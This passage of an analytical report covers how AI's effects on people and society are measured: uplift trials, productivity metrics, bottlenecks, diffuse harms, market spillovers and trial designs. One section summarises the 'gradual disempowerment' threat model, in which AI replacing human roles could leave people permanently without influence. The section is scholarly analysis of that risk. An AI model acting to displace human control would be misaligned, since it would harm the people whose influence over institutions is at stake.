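AI could still have made a large difference in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

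The researchers therefore also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a positive main result would have been. But it fits with another finding. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and a count of finished sequences leaves out this partial progress.

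Several things may explain why good test scores did not lead to clearer gains. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some practical skills are also easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did not do better.

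Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped. By contrast, the developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's help even after using it, perhaps because they had no failed experiments to correct their impression.

The models in the biology trial date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, specialised software or more experienced users might produce a larger effect. The trial still shows why a written test of a model can't replace this kind of measurement, since the test doesn't measure how well people can use the model's answers.

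### Saving time and producing value

Biologists can check whether a laboratory task has succeeded, but in office work, people often change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones the same person chooses to do when AI is available:

uplift on old tasks = time for the old tasks without AI / time for them with AI

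uplift on new tasks = time for the new tasks without AI / time for them with AI

uplift in value = value produced with AI / value produced without it

For example, someone with a 40-hour week might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20, and spend the other 39 hours using it to do her usual work at 1.2 times her previous pace. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 + 39 × 1.2 = 66.8 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 66.8/40, or 1.67.

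But without AI, she would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboard. Suppose it is worth only as much as two hours of her ordinary work before she had AI. The week's output is then worth 2 + 46.8 = 48.8 ordinary hours, and her uplift in value is 48.8/40, or 1.22. If she had kept to her old tasks, the uplift would have been 1.2. Almost all of her gain in speed therefore comes from the dashboard.

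METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", because people take them on only once they take little time. If the dashboard would have taken 200 hours by hand, the uplift on new tasks would rise to 6.2, but the value of the week's work would stay the same. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that time savings on new tasks can exaggerate the gain in value by any factor.

They also show that, under certain assumptions, uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones. One assumption is that people divide their time to produce as much value as possible, and the inequality can fail if they don't. For example, if the dashboard is worthless and she builds it for fun, her week is worth only 1.17 times what it was before AI, less than if she had ignored the dashboard.

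The same effect can distort estimates for whole occupations. Tamkin and McCrory estimated that people regularly use Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for these tasks by 80%. This implies a productivity gain of about 17%. METR suspects the estimate is too high. A translator might use Claude for the paragraphs where it helps most, or to translate extra paragraphs that nobody would have paid for before. An 80% saving on observed requests therefore may not apply to all translation.

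Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap is in the direction the dashboard example suggests, but METR had expected it to be larger.

The answers may still be too high. METR recruited people through GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the overconfidence in the first trial. Seven respondents gave figures of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work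 by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Records of actual AI use avoid some of these problems, but time savings estimated from them still don't measure the value gained. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks they did with Claude Code, a coding agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose which tasks to use an agent for and may not have done some of them without it.

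### From more code to more finished software

A company can measure productivity by counting what people produce instead of asking them how productive they feel. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month at the start of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

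AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Depending on the method, the average gain after adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, and not every estimate was statistically significant. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

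The company set a target for the number of pull requests, but the data suggest that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when individual developers started using AI rather than when the company announced the target. But the researchers acknowledge that none of their checks shows how much the additional code accomplished.

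Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by about 44% in those created since 2022 compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI on mature projects. The difference could also mean that AI works better with the modern programming tools that newer projects tend to use.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped partly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

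The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A trial that timed only the people writing code would have missed the extra work for reviewers.

Demirer and colleagues studied many more developers and tracked the gains further towards the finished product. Their estimates combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

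| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at every stage, but comparing the top and bottom rows exaggerates how much. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the economists did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because they can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140% instead of 180%, so 140% is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

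The rows also cover different developers. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out developers with no releases before adoption, and most had none. Developers who regularly release software are probably more active than average, and AI raised commits less among active developers. Part of the decline down the table may come from this change in sample. A count of releases can also miss improvements, because a team that publishes an update every month may put more into each one without publishing more often.

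The app-store data showed more new apps but no more total usage, and this finding doesn't depend on the number of releases per developer. The usage figures cover only an app's first three months, and a growing share of new apps has failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether good apps need longer to find users. They also have no data on software that companies build for internal use, where AI could save a lot of work without any app appearing in a store.

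### Why a large gain at one stage can shrink

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, explains how a large gain in one part of a process can become a modest gain overall. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 12% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%, so the project takes 52% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5 times, because the other work would still take 40% of the original time.

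The gain is smaller still if AI creates extra work elsewhere. If longer reviews increase the remaining work from 40% to 50% of the original project time, the project takes 62% of that time and the speedup falls to 1.6. But the remaining work can also shrink. At the company with the target, AI took over part of the reviewing, so a calculation that assumed unchanged human review would have underestimated the speedup.

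Amdahl's law describes the time needed for a fixed set of tasks, so it gives uplift on old tasks. Demirer and colleagues instead model how extra output at one stage affects the output of the next. If one stage produces *A* times as much and people put the same effort into the following stage, output there rises by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the later stage depends on material from the earlier one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily more material can make up for a lack of human effort. Extra code is almost useless without extra review when σ is close to zero, but it can largely replace review when σ is above 1.

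The economists estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an infinite amount would raise it by barely more. In this model, a tool that helps a little with releasing software could therefore be more useful than one that writes far more code.

The pattern in the data is what bottlenecks in human effort would produce, but the change in sample could also contribute to it. The model keeps human effort at later stages fixed, whereas a real company can move people from writing code to reviewing it. If companies do this, more of the gain may reach users over time.

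### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Bottlenecks also make it hard to tell how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this means for the output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

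Kwa starts from a standard economic formula in which research output is proportional to

(amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and code increases eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. It depends much more on β, which he is uncertain about. The factor is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7.

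The formula also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and Kwa considers several reasons why it might not be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote longer code for tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code lengthened as much, and AI helped less with important code than with other code, the estimate would fall to about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write more code that contributes little to their research. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

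The GitHub data are a reason for more caution. Demirer and colleagues found a 17.3-fold increase in lines of code. The same formula would imply that developers' output had more than quadrupled, but their releases rose by only 30%. This suggests that the number of lines is a poor starting point, though it doesn't refute Kwa's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers do different work and releases are not a complete measure of value.

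Anthropic's own conclusion about its overall progress sounds lower. Kwa reports that the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Anthropic has not published how it worked this out. The two judgements may be compatible, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the overall speedup is roughly the speedup of human research work raised to the power of 0.55. Researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would then make progress only about 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to produce 3.5 times as much to double the rate of progress.

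Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research Claude leads. This measures who does the work, which can change a lot without a similar change in the pace of progress. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions of American developers, but they attribute only a 3.6% rise in code contributions to AI. Similarly, if an AI system did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, then by Amdahl's formula the company would complete the same research only 1.33 times as fast.

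The index could also rise because Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Their effect on progress would depend on how valuable they were, as with the dashboard. To know whether AI has doubled the pace, Anthropic would need to estimate how far its models would have advanced in the same months with the same computing power but without AI's help, because it can't observe this directly.

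## What makes an effect diffuse, and why tests of single systems miss it

Uplift trials work best when AI makes a noticeable difference to the people who use it and doesn't affect anyone else. Some of the effects that worry people most don't meet these conditions, because each user's share may be too small to notice or the effect may reach people who never used the system.

### A definition

Let *τᵢ* be the difference an AI system makes to person *i*'s outcome, compared with a world without the system. The total effect is the sum of all the *τᵢ*. The effect is diffuse if no small group accounts for most of the total, and if each *τᵢ* is small compared with how much that person's outcome varies anyway. For example, someone whose weight goes up and down by a kilogram from day to day can't notice a gain of 20 grams or trace it to a cause, even with a perfect scale.

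Suppose a chatbot's wordy answers take each of 10 million users an extra 30 seconds a day to read. The total is large, about 83,000 hours a day. The effect is also immediate and direct, and the developer could measure it by testing shorter answers on some users. It is diffuse because people's reading time varies by many minutes a day for other reasons.

An effect can be delayed, indirect or unmeasured without being diffuse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) deals with effects that carry over from one exchange to the next, as when a model's early answer changes what the user asks later. These effects take time, but a single user may bear all of the harm. If a doctor relies on an AI summary that omits an allergy, the harm reaches the patient indirectly, through the doctor's decision. If the hospital keeps no record of such errors, the harm is also unmeasured, but anyone could find it by examining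 that patient's case, which wouldn't work for a diffuse effect.

### Four cases

An effect that ends up diffuse may be easy to detect at an earlier point. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a bank employee to transfer $20 million. At first, the loss is concentrated in one bank and one transaction. If the bank then recovers the money by charging 10 million customers $2 each, the cost to customers is diffuse, but investigators can still discover the fraud from the original transaction without surveying customers.

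A slight loss of skill in each of millions of users is a clear example of a diffuse effect. Suppose the users' average test score falls by 0.02 standard deviations. Everyone could have lost 0.02, or 1% of users could have lost two standard deviations while the rest lost nothing. Only the evenly spread loss is diffuse, because teachers or employers would probably notice a loss of two standard deviations in one person.

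A loss of variety in writing fits the definition less well. If a thousand pupils ask a chatbot for help with an essay on the same novel, every essay may improve, yet 600 of them may make the same argument. We can assign each essay a share of this loss, for instance by measuring how much closer it has moved to the average essay, but nobody can see that share by reading the essay alone. Weidinger and colleagues list growing uniformity in knowledge and creative work among the risks that appear only at the level of the whole system.

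Machine-written filings can flood a court even if each one is competent. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from filing to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a court can process 100 filings a week and receives 90, the average is a tenth of a week. If it receives 99, the average is a whole week, so 10% more filings make the process take ten times as long. The delay would be obvious to a clerk who counts the filings, but its causes are diffuse. No single filing is to blame, since each takes up only 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

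### How many people a trial needs

In a two-group trial, *n* people use a system and *n* others don't. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They often want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* shows that the true effect must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80% of trials give a result no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations,

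*d* = 2.8√(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, suggested rounding this to 16/*d*² and memorising it. He warned that the rule is rough and applies only to this significance level and power. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21.

A trial needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 39,000 per group for an effect of 0.02. The effect is 25 times smaller, so the trial must be 625 times larger. With about 77 people per group, as in the biology trial, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

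An effect that is smaller for each person can still matter more in total if it reaches more people. Suppose the time people spend on routine tasks has a standard deviation of ten minutes a day. If a tool slows 10,000 people by half a standard deviation, each person loses five minutes a day, and together they lose about 830 hours a day. If a tool slows 100 million people by 0.02 standard deviations, each person loses 12 seconds a day, and together they lose about 330,000 hours a day.

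Small changes matter more when there is a threshold, even if 12 seconds may be too little time for anyone to do something useful. Suppose exam scores follow a normal distribution and people fail if they score more than two standard deviations below the original average. If everyone's score falls by 0.02 standard deviations, the failure rate rises from 2.28% to 2.39%. Among 100 million people, that is about 110,000 more failures, and none of those people could show that AI was responsible. Public health experts reason in a similar way. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's insight that reducing a small risk for many people often improves health more than reducing a large risk for a few.

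Recruiting 78,000 people would not be enough, because even a small bias can distort the measurement of a small effect. If 1% of one group drops out, and those people would have scored two standard deviations below average, the group's average rises by 0.02 standard deviations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that people in the control group may use AI without permission. If 30% of them do, and AI affects them as much as it affects the treatment group, the measured difference shrinks by 30% and the trial needs about twice as many people.

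Once everyone uses AI, there is no unexposed group to compare with. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if a whole population is equally exposed to a cause of disease, studies within that population can't detect that cause, only what makes some people more susceptible. Similarly, if all pupils use the same assistant, researchers might find that those who practise least lose the most skill, and attribute the loss to lack of practice alone.

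### When users gain at the expense of others

The calculation also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether other people use AI. When it does depend on this, the effect is called interference. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which people influence others they are connected to, from competitive spillovers, in which a change for one participant in a market affects its competitors.

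Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and applicants with AI-written letters are three times as likely to get a job as those without. The letters don't create any jobs or make anyone better at them.

| Share of applicants using AI letters | Chance with an AI letter | Chance without one | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | – | 10% |

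A trial that gave AI letters to half the applicants would find a gain of ten percentage points. Compared with a world without AI, the users' chances would rise by only five points, and the other applicants' chances would fall by five. If everyone used AI letters, the gain would vanish. The trial correctly measures the advantage of having an AI letter when half of your competitors don't, but not the effect of giving AI letters to everyone. The same difficulty arises when a government expands a pilot programme. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) explains that policymakers must then anticipate indirect effects across the whole market as well as the direct ones.

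In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers write proposals to win jobs, gave some paying members a tool that writes proposals tailored to a job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimate that access to the tool raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although this result isn't robust. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by about half. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for proposals written without it. A comparison of users and non-users would miss this change because it affected both groups.

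The loss of information may also change who gets hired. Before AI, a tailored proposal took effort, and better workers were more willing to make that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same website to simulate a market in which proposals no longer reveal anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, while overall hiring fell by only 1.5%. The model also predicts 5% lower wages. Cui and colleagues found no change in actual wages or overall hiring, but they had only five months of data after the launch, and most proposals still didn't use the tool.

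### When a trial finds too little

Interference can also hide an effect. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they are just as likely to steal a car with LoJack as one without. But the risk of arrest may discourage them from stealing cars at all. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports an estimate by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that every three transmitters installed in central cities prevent one theft a year. A trial that compared theft rates for cars with and without LoJack would find no effect, because both groups benefit.

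Visible precautions may have the opposite problem. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt note that barbed wire and deadbolts may shift crime to people without them. A trial that compared protected homes with unprotected neighbours would then overstate the benefit, because it would count the neighbours' extra burglaries as part of it.

Digital systems can spread benefits or harms to a control group too. If half the programmers on a project get an agent that fixes bugs in shared code, the other half also get better code. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a platform that uses data from all its users to recommend content. If treated users behave differently, the system may learn from them and change what the control group sees, which makes the measured difference too small. The platform updates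 its models in batches, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Why testing one model isn't enough

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example to explain their three layers of evaluation. At the capability layer, evaluators check how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe these statements, which depends on who the users are and whether the product labels AI-generated content. At the systemic impact layer, they examine effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which also depend on how people share information and whether institutions check facts. The framework draws on safety engineering, where engineers learned that testing each component separately isn't enough when people and software interact in complex ways.

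A test of AI's impact on people may measure only the model's behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* scored ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users. Such a test may show that a model encourages dependence, but it doesn't measure whether real people become dependent or what happens to a society in which millions do.

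The argument that no test of a single model can reveal systemic effects has three premises:

1. A test of a single model observes its outputs and, at most, the reactions of the people who take part.
2. Systemic effects also depend on how many people use the model, what other AI systems do, and how non-users and institutions respond.
3. These conditions can change the systemic effect even if the model's test results stay the same.

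So we can't predict the systemic effect from the test results alone. For example, the model writes the same application letters whether one applicant uses it or all of them do, but its effect on who gets the jobs is different.

### The case of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

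1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI may replace people in most of these roles, because firms and governments that keep humans in charge could lose out to competitors that don't.
3. Systems that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to influence them.
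4. A loss of influence in one system can spread to others. For example, companies can use profits from automation to lobby for laws that favour more automation.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

None of these steps requires a faulty model or a plan to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its operators specified. A benchmark can measure whether a model processes tax returns without errors, but not whether the government still depends on its citizens' taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event.

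Much of the argument depends on the third premise. Part of the evidence for it is that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. But many states look after retired people, who do little paid work. Retired people can still vote, and they have working relatives, so the example doesn't refute the premise. It does suggest that political rights can protect people with little economic leverage, at least while others still have some.

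### Forecasts and adaptation

A test of a single model can still help forecast systemic effects. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies can give early insights. If a test shows that a model can write an acceptable court filing for a few cents, an analyst who knows the court's capacity and can estimate how many people will use the model can predict a backlog. Sometimes a test can even rule an effect out, since a model that can't write acceptable filings won't flood a court with them. Single-model test results are therefore useful, but not enough on their own. Even that conclusion would be doubtful in practice if scores accurately predicted later social changes for many models without information about adoption or institutions.

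Institutions also respond to AI, which makes forecasts harder. A court can charge higher fees or hire more clerks. On Freelancer.com, employers began to pay more attention to workers' reputation scores. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for including feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that slows it down. People might protest, organise or change the rules long before they lose control. But Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

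Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions could keep each other in check. States can regulate companies, but companies can also influence states, and both have reasons to automate. A remedy may also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI profits and supports citizens who have lost their jobs, citizens depend on the state while the state depends less on them. These are good reasons not to take successful adaptation for granted, but they don't show that it will fail. Adaptation can also create problems. For instance, employers who rely on reputation scores may favour established workers over newcomers.

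### What would count against a claim of diffuse harm

Claims about effects that nobody notices can easily become untestable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect gradual disempowerment until they have given up authority, and adds that the idea still needs a formal definition. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, rapid growth may hide people's loss of economic influence. If both a weak economy and a booming one count as signs of disempowerment, economic growth can't be evidence either way.

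A claim of diffuse harm is testable only if it specifies the outcome, the people affected, the minimum size of the effect, the period and the comparison. For example, one could claim that regular use of an AI assistant lowers pupils' unaided writing scores by at least 0.02 standard deviations within three years. A fair comparison of two groups of 39,000 pupils that found no difference would count against this claim, because its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.014 to 0.014. With 63 pupils in each group, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35, so finding no difference would be almost no evidence against an effect of 0.02.

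To measure disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as workers' share of national income, AI's share of economic output, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Workers' share of US output has stayed around 60% for over a century. If it stays there because companies hardly use AI, that would not test their argument, which is about what happens after AI replaces people. A fall would not prove the argument either, because people might keep their influence through votes or ownership.

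The most relevant evidence against the third premise would come from places where AI had taken over much of the work. If governments there remained as responsive to voters as governments elsewhere, and people could still reverse automated decisions they disliked, the premise would look much weaker. Researchers could also test a smaller step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well, yet outcompete people working alone. If such teams' work reflected people's values equally well, or if customers consistently rejected work that didn't, that route to disempowerment would be less plausible. Nobody can test in advance whether a loss of influence would be permanent.

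## Methods that can detect long-run and diffuse effects

To measure an effect that nobody notices, researchers need many people, enough time and a fair comparison with people the AI system hasn't affected. Few studies have all three. Medicine and economics have several designs that work with less, and researchers have begun to apply some of them to AI.

### Following people through a randomised trial

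A longitudinal trial tests how using a system changes people over weeks or years. Researchers measure everyone at the start, randomly assign them to groups and measure them again later. The first measurement makes small effects much easier to detect, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed before the trial. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, this adjustment multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs only 36% as many people.

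*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked for personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever the person liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

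In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The trial can't show that heavier use caused these differences, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat. Lonely people may simply chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT with each other but not with going without one.

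The study's size also limits which effects it can detect. It divided participants among nine combinations of three voices and three conversation types, with about 109 people in each. By the sample-size rule in the previous section, comparing two groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or larger, before any adjustment for starting scores. Four weeks is also too short to show whether people lose a skill over several years.

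Researchers could test the effect of the amount of use without forbidding anyone to use AI. They could offer a free subscription to a random half of the participants and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises the share of regular users from 40% to 60%, and average loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations. If the offer affects loneliness only by making people regular users, the 20% of participants who became regular users because of it must have become lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations on average. The drawback is that the trial has to be large enough to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

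Longer trials have other problems. More people drop out, and some of the control group start using AI. Developers also replace the model before the results arrive, so even a reliable result from a five-year trial would be about a discontinued product.

### Varying the share of users from place to place

When people compete with each other, a trial also has to measure what happens to those who don't get the treatment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* for a French programme that helped young, educated people look for work. They randomly set the share of job seekers to be assigned to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals within each market.

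Let *Y*₁(*p*) be the average outcome of people with the treatment in places where a share *p* of people have it, and *Y*₀(*p*) the average outcome of people without it in the same places. The design measures three different effects:

advantage over untreated neighbours = *Y*₁(*p*) − *Y*₀(*p*)

spillover on untreated people = *Y*₀(*p*) − *Y*₀(0)

effect on the whole place = *pY*₁(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*Y*₀(*p*) − *Y*₀(0)

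An ordinary trial measures only how much better treated people do than their untreated neighbours, which was ten percentage points in the earlier example of AI-written application letters. Only a comparison with places without AI letters would show that half of that difference came from the other applicants' losses and that the place as a whole gained nothing.

The French programme had a similar problem. Crépon and colleagues found that the young people assigned to it were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly from displacing job seekers who didn't get the help, especially in weak labour markets. The programme had very little net benefit. Without untreated markets for comparison, the researchers would probably have judged it a success.

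The AI trials described so far assigned individuals or tasks, so they couldn't measure such spillovers. Freelancer.com could have measured them by giving its proposal-writing tool to a different share of members in each category of work. A government could similarly vary the share of students who get AI tutors from school to school, and a company could vary the share of staff who get AI assistants across its call centres.

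The main drawback is lower statistical precision, because people in the same place resemble each other. For example, 100 pupils at one school provide less information about a school-wide effect than 100 pupils at 100 schools. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between places. If it is only 0.02, a trial with 100 pupils in each of 200 schools provides as much information for comparing schools as a trial with 20,000/(1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 6,700, independent pupils.

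The design also needs places that are reasonably separate. Pupils at a school without AI tutors can use a chatbot at home, and applicants for remote jobs compete with people in other cities. If an effect, such as a change in what newspapers print, reaches the whole country at once, there may be no unaffected place left for comparison.

### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Researchers who can't assign AI at random can compare two groups that were affected to different degrees by its spread. They measure how much each group changed after AI arrived and subtract one change from the other. This cancels out any constant difference between the groups, but the comparison is fair only if both would have followed the same trend without AI.

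*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses this method to examine young workers' jobs. It comes closer than any other study so far to testing the conjecture that AI leaves fewer openings for beginners. The data come from the payroll company ADP and cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by how well language models could do or speed up their tasks.

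From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 0.89/1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the others, which is the widely reported 19% gap. A year earlier, the same calculation gave a gap of 15%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, which makes a collapse in demand for these occupations a less likely explanation. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

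The effect is concentrated among young people but hard to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been at most about 1.2% higher. Total employment rose by 6% over the period, so the missing jobs are easy to overlook unless someone divides the data by both age and occupation.

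Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and their own checks show why. They also compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with data since 2018, and adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjustment | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
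| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

The last estimate is compatible with no gap. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. If AI is especially good at what people learn at college, it will reduce jobs for graduates most, and education is then part of how AI affects jobs rather than a separate cause. The data can't show which interpretation is right, so it is best to treat the results with and without this adjustment as a range.

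The two groups of occupations also didn't follow the same trend before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, and part of their later fall reversed that boom. But by November 2022 the groups had returned to roughly their relative positions of 2018 and 2019, and the gap between them then grew well beyond its level in those years.

The size of the effect is uncertain for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where changes in how the survey weights its respondents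 may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have moved to firms outside the payroll sample, in which case the payroll data would overstate the fall in their employment.

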